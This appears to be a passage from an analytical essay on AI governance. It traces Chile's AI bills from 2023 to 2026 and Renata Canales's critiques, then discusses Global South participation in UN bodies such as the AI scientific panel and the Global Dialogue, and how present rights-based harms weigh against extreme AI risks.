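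Governments may also fail to carry out the initiatives they list. The Inter-American Development Bank argued in 2026 that the region plans much more than it implements. If so, the greater danger may be that governments never adopt useful systems, and each new condition on adoption could add to the delay. But a government will also struggle to carry out its plans if it has not worked out what it needs. And as Alerta Niñez shows, a state can be slow to implement its strategy and still use risky systems that were never part of it.

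### The 2023 bill

Companies are not bound by a policy, so the debate moved to Congress. The bill on digital sovereignty that Canales discussed in her Spanish slides is almost certainly the deputies' bill of April 2023, Boletín 15.869-19. She does not name it, but two of her more specific comments fit the text of *Proyecto de ley que regula los sistemas de inteligencia artificial* (2023), whose article 10 deals with informing the public and whose list of high-risk uses leaves out health.

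Canales welcomed the bill's aim of digital sovereignty and its attempt to balance innovation with fundamental rights. She also liked its consumer protection, concern about discrimination, ban on systems of unacceptable risk, general transparency duties and promise of a democratic debate on ethics. Most of these come from the preamble, which states aims but creates no duties. The ban was also weaker than it looked, because police could still use remote biometric identification, including facial recognition, to find a suspect in any crime in the Penal Code if a court agreed.

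She wanted changes on five points:

- **Definition.** The bill defined AI by a list of techniques. Canales preferred a definition based on what a system does, such as producing predictions, recommendations or decisions.
- **Risk.** She asked for ways to evaluate and benchmark it.
- **High-risk uses.** The list was too short, and she gave health as an example. The bill did have a catch-all clause for systems that posed a comparable risk to health, safety or rights, but a hospital would have had to guess whether it applied.
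- **Information.** People had a right to know that they were dealing with an AI system, but not to know its limits or where its data came from. Makers of high-risk systems had to describe the limits in the instructions for use, which a patient or benefit claimant might never see.
- **Sanctions.** Canales questioned these without giving details. The bill set a single fine of 200 UTM, a Chilean tax unit, for a small firm and a multinational alike.

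Her list leaves out the bill's requirement that everyone who developed, sold or used an AI system, whatever its risk, get permission in advance from a national commission and renew it every five years. This may be the bill's biggest practical problem. Taken literally, the requirement covered even a student using a chatbot, and a commission with that workload would have had little time for systems like Alerta Niñez.

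### The general AI bill in late 2026

Gabriel Boric's government introduced its own bill, Boletín 16.821-19, in the Chamber of Deputies on 7 May 2024, according to the Supreme Court's opinion on the text (Poder Judicial, 2024). Congress merged it with the deputies' bill, and Amunátegui, Aránguiz and Jara (2025) analyse the two together in *Ley de inteligencia artificial*. By then, the government had also drawn on a Senate working group of more than 100 specialists.

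The merged bill, now in the Senate, addresses at least two of Canales's objections. According to CNN Chile's *Avanza en el Senado proyecto de ley* (2026), the bill strictly limits AI in health, as well as in education, employment and public order, and allows fines of up to 20,000 UTM, a hundred times the old figure. It also sorts systems into four risk levels and creates a body to audit the high-risk ones.

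President José Antonio Kast's government announced in August 2026 that it would replace the bill's whole text. T13's *El radical cambio que prepara Kast al proyecto de ley* (2026) reports that the science minister, Ximena Lincolao, called Boric's bill incongruous and too close to Europe's approach of prevention and prohibition. She looked to the United States and Singapore as models and wanted to encourage investment. Corvalán's *Las advertencias que asoman con el giro del gobierno* (2026) reports that experts warned the hard part would be cutting bureaucracy without leaving rights unprotected.

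The minister's draft then met technical, legal and fiscal objections from the finance ministry, the president's advisers and the ministry that deals with Congress, according to Cooperativa's *"Pasada de máquina" de Lincolao a la ley de IA* (2026). One proposal would have let technology firms write off 100 percent of their investments early for tax purposes, at a cost to the treasury.

The Senate's committee on science and the future waited for the replacement text, but it did not come. In November the committee unanimously approved the existing bill in principle and sent it to the full Senate. The committee set a provisional deadline of 4 December for all amendments, including the ministry's. The bill is separate from one on deepfakes, which deputies approved in principle in July with 128 votes, according to Cooperativa's *Diputados aprobaron en general proyecto que regula la IA* (2026).

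Data protection, the first precondition in Canales's slides, may also have to wait. Chile has passed a new law and created an agency to enforce it, but in October a Senate committee backed a one-year delay, to December 2027. According to Senado de Chile's *Protección de datos personales* (2026), the delay is meant to give companies and public bodies more time to adapt and the agency time to write its rules.

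## Who takes part in writing global AI rules

Chile's Congress can decide how Chilean hospitals and ministries use AI, but the country's regulators will also consult international guidelines and standards that other people write. In her 2023 essay, Canales notes that Southern countries rely more on such advice because they are short of specialists. They therefore have more to lose when it doesn't suit them. She wants Southern participants to help shape the advice, and inviting them to comment on a finished draft would not be enough.

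### What participation requires

Canales criticizes how UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, consulted people while drafting guidance on how states should regulate online platforms, including those that don't use AI. She thought the aim was laudable because the guidance could help governments and make their rules more consistent. But she says that a few hand-picked experts advised UNESCO at the start, and that Southern experts and civil society got the information they needed only in the later stages. She calls this one of many cases in which international bodies have treated such groups as an afterthought.

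The timing mattered because Canales objected to the document's design. She wanted flexible principles that would respect each country's legal tradition on free expression. Participants who join late can propose a better clause, but they can hardly persuade the drafters to start again with a different kind of document. However, Canales gives no dates or numbers for the two stages, and she does not name a clause that earlier Southern input would have changed.

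Few governments, companies, research institutes or civil society groups in the South have the money and staff to study technology regulation or follow negotiations abroad, so early entry is of little use to most of them. Canales wants investment in all the skills this work takes, so that Southern participants can be independent and represent a range of views. She also warns that if technology regulation is treated as an entirely new field, only technologists will seem qualified to discuss it, and the discussion will lose human rights defenders who have worked with marginalised groups for years.

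Canales thinks participation continues after a rule takes effect. Technology companies publish transparency reports, hire outside auditors and answer to voluntary bodies such as Facebook's Oversight Board. She asks, without answering, how Southern groups could join such mechanisms or build their own, and how Southern users could help enforce standards written in other countries. She draws on Agustina del Campo of the University of Palermo in Argentina, who argues that thinking about oversight makes legislators state what a rule is for and test whether it can work. Canales suggests this could help countries with few resources decide where to spend them.

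### The study of 17 institutions

In October 2023 the UN Secretary-General announced an advisory body on AI. The body's interim report that December listed seven functions that global AI institutions might perform and named existing organisations as examples, but did not examine how well those organisations worked. *AI Global Governance* (Canales, McDonald and Barber, 2024), a draft study of 17 institutions, tried to fill this gap. Global Partners Digital published it in April 2024 with the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL).

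The authors put two sets of questions to each institution. The first covered which human rights it affects, for better or worse, from the right to life to the right to education. The second covered how it operates, using ten criteria that included transparency, funding, independence and openness to outsiders. They asked, for example, what keeps marginalised groups out, whether any money is set aside for civil society, and whether people can appeal against a decision.

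| Institution | Role of outsiders | What the authors would keep or change |
|---|---|---|
| CERN, the European nuclear physics laboratory | Can use its published research, but have no part in decisions | Keep the open research; let civil society contribute to decisions |
| GAVI, the vaccine alliance | Civil society has a permanent board seat; people who receive the vaccines have no direct voice | Keep the mixed board; give beneficiaries a way in |
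| IPCC, the UN climate science panel | Can observe; most of the experts are from the North | Bring in more Southern experts; work faster than its cycle of about five years |
| Two UN committees that monitor human rights treaties | Civil society can contribute at predictable stages and influence the results | Keep this process; stop states from nominating the experts |
| SWIFT, the bank messaging network | None | Not recommended as a model |

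CERN and GAVI show that openness has drawbacks. The authors think CERN avoids gridlock because it is insulated from particular governments and companies, yet they also want civil society to have some input. They don't explain how much CERN could open up before it lost that advantage. GAVI, a public-private partnership, gives civil society some power on its board, but it also brings in business. Critics mentioned in the study say that GAVI has favoured new, expensive vaccines over wider access to cheaper ones. A similar board for AI would probably include the few companies that already control most of the computing power. The authors still see GAVI as a partial model because it negotiates with powerful drug companies on behalf of countries that would have little bargaining power on their own.

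The study is more useful as a list of design problems than as a ranking. It gives no scores and relies mostly on published reports, press coverage and court cases, with a limited number of interviews. The authors say it is not a full human rights impact assessment. They chose institutions that the interim report or earlier academic work had mentioned, and left out technical standards bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization. One of the 17 institutions, a proposed UN advisory mechanism on digital human rights, did not exist yet, so they could assess only the plan.

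Canales and colleagues recommended that the UN assess the human rights impact of any new AI body before creating it, and publish the findings. They also reduced the seven functions to four and put them in order:

1. scientific research and risk monitoring
2. coordination of legal and technical standards, based on human rights
3. access to knowledge, data and infrastructure
4. accountability, including emergency response, enforcement and remedies for victims

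They ranked the first two highest because these were urgent and suited the UN's strengths, while the other two needed more agreement among states. They also thought it unsafe to spread AI before anyone could monitor its risks. A poor country might reasonably prefer a different order, since it can do little with standards for a technology it doesn't have.

### What the UN created

In September 2024 the UN's member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, which provided for a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI. They spent much of the following year negotiating the details. An early draft proposed that an independent committee help choose the panel and that the whole Dialogue be open to stakeholders, according to Global Partners Digital's *Final Stretch, High Stakes*, an unsigned post from June 2025. The next draft gave states more control over the panel and confined stakeholders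 to a single plenary segment. The G77 and China, the main negotiating group of developing countries, would not support that draft. They wanted more help for developing countries and insisted on the primacy of member states, which left civil society little room.

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), which states adopted on 26 August 2025, is a compromise. The AI panel it establishes has 40 members who serve in a personal capacity for three years. The Secretary-General nominates them after an open call, and the General Assembly appoints them. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, so at least 20 nationalities must be represented even though AI development is concentrated in two countries. One co-chair comes from a developed country and one from a developing country. The panel's annual report summarises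 evidence without prescribing policy, which is close to what Canales and her co-authors had recommended.

The Dialogue meets for up to two days a year, alternating between Geneva and New York, and excludes military AI. Governments and other stakeholders discuss topics including human rights, safety and the needs of developing countries. Neither the panel nor the Dialogue can investigate a company or penalise a state, so Southern groups gain no share in oversight. Canales can't easily object to this omission in a first step, since the 2024 study put accountability last.

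Money is the more serious shortfall. The UN secretariat has to support both bodies from existing resources, and the resolution only encourages states, companies and other donors to pay for travel from developing countries. Donors must disclose these contributions, which partly addresses Canales's concern about hidden influence. But a small organisation in Bolivia still can't plan to attend unless a donor agrees to pay.

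### The Geneva meeting

Even this limited forum was new for many governments. In September 2025, Tech Policy Press' *UN Reaches Consensus on AI* noted that the forum would put more than 100 countries on an equal footing after earlier processes, such as those of the G7 and the OECD, had largely excluded them. Secretary-General António Guterres said at the opening of the first Dialogue on 6 July 2026 that it gave "every country a seat at the table", according to ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026).

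CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that delegations from 163 countries attended the Dialogue, along with more than 1,000 organisations from business, civil society, academia and elsewhere. The co-chairs were Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia (United Nations, 2026). The organisers invited stakeholders as well as states to apply to co-chair the thematic discussions (Digital Watch, *UN invites leaders for AI governance dialogue*). Raman Jit Singh Chima of the Association for Progressive Communications, an international civil society network, gave a keynote in the high-level governmental segment (Chima, 2026, *APC's keynote address at the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*). Stakeholders had a bigger role than the worst draft had suggested.

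Civil society groups were still dissatisfied. Five coalitions set out their complaints in the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026). They praised the co-chairs but said that women and Indigenous Peoples were underrepresented and that civil society had few chances to talk directly with governments. They asked for help with visas, especially for people from the South, at least two weeks' notice of changes to panels, and a way to contribute for people who could not attend or speak. Global Partners Digital and Derechos Digitales both belong to one of the five, the Global Digital Rights Coalition (2026), but the report presents the views of the coalitions, not of Canales personally.

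Visas and notice periods can determine who attends. A group in Geneva can send someone at a day's notice, while one in Asunción may need weeks to get a visa and a ticket. The figure of 1,000 organisations is therefore weak evidence of Southern participation without a breakdown by country and by who spoke.

The governments' speeches raise a harder problem for Canales, who wants both a larger Southern voice and rules based on human rights. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) found that the statement from the G77 and China, the largest group of Southern governments, did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom. Uruguay's did, as did those of the European Union and Australia, while Japan's and Türkiye's did not mention human rights either. The divide does not run neatly between North and South, and leaving human rights out of one statement doesn't amount to opposing them. Canales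 writes in her essay that the South has no shortage of recognition for human rights treaties, but a government can recognise a treaty and still have other priorities when it negotiates about AI.

EJIL: Talk! thought the Dialogue could deliver commitments on only one recurring theme, access to the technology. Canales and her co-authors had placed that function third. The co-chairs' summary partly reconciles the two positions. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the summary's four areas of "emerging convergence", which include respect for human rights throughout the life of a system and the view that countries need capacity as well as access. None of the four mentions the bans that Global Partners Digital had asked the co-chairs to include in the official outcomes.

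### Who decides next, and how fast

The second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, could have more influence on rules. Its co-chairs must hold consultations among governments to agree on priorities for international AI governance. The co-chairs must take other stakeholders' contributions into account, but only governments agree on the priorities. The results will inform a review of the Compact. The General Assembly may also use that review to decide whether the panel and the Dialogue continue on their present terms.

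Schoemaker (2026), in *UN's Global Digital Compact Review Could Sideline the Global South*, warns that a little-watched procedural decision about the review's scope may come before the next Secretary-General takes office on 1 January 2027. The new co-chairs were already shaping their plans by November 2026, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). If Canales is right about the need to join early, a Southern group that waits for the New York meeting will be too late to influence what is discussed there.

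Including everyone also makes agreement slow. In Geneva someone asked Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, how the UN could give the South real power instead of "a performative seat at the table". She answered that agreement among 193 member states was "almost impossible", as Stokel-Walker reported in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI* (2026). Canales and her co-authors had warned in 2024 that consensus can lead to paralysis, especially when it means unanimity, and that it lets states remove inconvenient evidence from scientific reports. They preferred a panel that gathers information from many people and says openly where experts disagree. Such a panel would protect the science, but states would still have to agree on any rules.

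Smaller coalitions could help their members long before the UN agreed on a treaty. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) suggests that countries pool computing power and expertise to depend less on the AI superpowers. It points to Brazil's AI plan, which supports 100 joint research projects with Latin American and African partners. But countries with no computers or experts to pool would need others to invite them, and the strongest members would probably set the terms. The UN is slower partly because it includes the weakest states by right.

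Civil society has its own inequalities. ICNL, the International Center for Not-for-Profit Law, says it helps partners from poorer countries take part in global forums and will "continue to elevate their concerns" when they can't. This is better than leaving those concerns out, but ICNL then chooses which ones to raise and how to phrase them. The 2024 study came from two European organisations and was based largely on publications, along with direct consultation with several members of civil society. Canales's employer, Global Partners Digital, is based in London. She brings years of work in Chile to her role, but she isn't a substitute for the groups she wants to see take part.

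Southern organisations can also speak for themselves. Before the Geneva meeting, Latin American and Caribbean civil society organizations (2026) published a joint position that described the region's historically "peripheral place" in forums on the digital economy. In March, on behalf of Derechos Digitales, Lara Castro (2026) urged the UN in *Intervention at the Stakeholder Consultation for the Global Dialogue on AI Governance* to base the process on human rights law. But nobody elected these groups, and an organisation with staff in a capital city may know little about a distant Indigenous community. An elected government has a stronger claim to speak for the whole country. Canales's answer is to include a range of participants, which makes it harder for any one of them to claim to speak for everyone but doesn't settle whose view should prevail when they disagree.

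### Present harms and extreme risks

Critics can object that a rights-based approach concentrates on present harms, such as surveillance and discrimination, and neglects the risk of a catastrophe caused by much more powerful AI. Global Partners Digital is open to this objection because, in its July 2026 call for bans, it described fabricated facts, deepfakes and manipulation as "not a distant risk but a present reality". It wanted to prohibit uses including mass biometric surveillance, social scoring and predictive policing. All of these could already harm people in Latin America, and governments could ban them now.

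The extreme risks, however, had become a mainstream concern at the UN. A UN News story on the eve of the Geneva meeting, Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026), listed avoiding such harm among the meeting's central questions. In its first report, the scientific panel warned that safeguards could not keep up with AI's growing capabilities, according to IISD, a research institute that covers UN negotiations.

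On 7 September 2026 Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, warned that AI could pose an "existential risk to humanity" and called for immediate action to reduce it (Euronews, *UN rights chief warns AI could pose ‘existential risk to humanity’*, 2026). He told the Human Rights Council that a handful of men held almost unlimited power over AI, and called for internationally agreed red lines (Stanciuc, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*, 2026). Türk evidently thought that human rights concerns about AI extended beyond its present harms.

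The 2024 study also addresses extreme risks. It accepts that AI could make weapons of mass destruction easier to obtain, relates this to the right to life, and says a global body would need to react quickly to an AI equivalent of the Fukushima nuclear accident. But it raises the concern that the UK's AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced models, could concentrate on safety and security at the expense of other rights. It also leaves emergency response to the last of its four stages, after states have agreed on more, which looks risky if a catastrophe could happen before then.

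Banning a dangerous use of AI and limiting a dangerous model require different kinds of enforcement. The Chilean government can forbid its police from using facial recognition, but it cannot inspect a model that a company is training in California, and a remedy for victims would do little after a global disaster. Protection has to come from tests and limits during development, so someone outside the company needs access to the model. One question in the 2024 study was how experts could examine advanced AI without breaching commercial confidentiality. For countries that build no such models, an international body may be the only way to influence the tests.

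AI companies had begun to discuss limits themselves. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for developers to slow down until safety work and independent oversight could catch up, and Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed the idea without helping to work out the details, according to Stokel-Walker's *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (2026). Canales opens *Finding a North Star for UN AI Governance*, a post dated 2 October 2026 and listed on Global Partners Digital's staff page, by saying that AI's effect on human rights should be a matter of choice, not chance, and asking who is called on to choose. If a few companies agreed to slow down, people in the Global South would be safer too, but they would have had no part in the decision.
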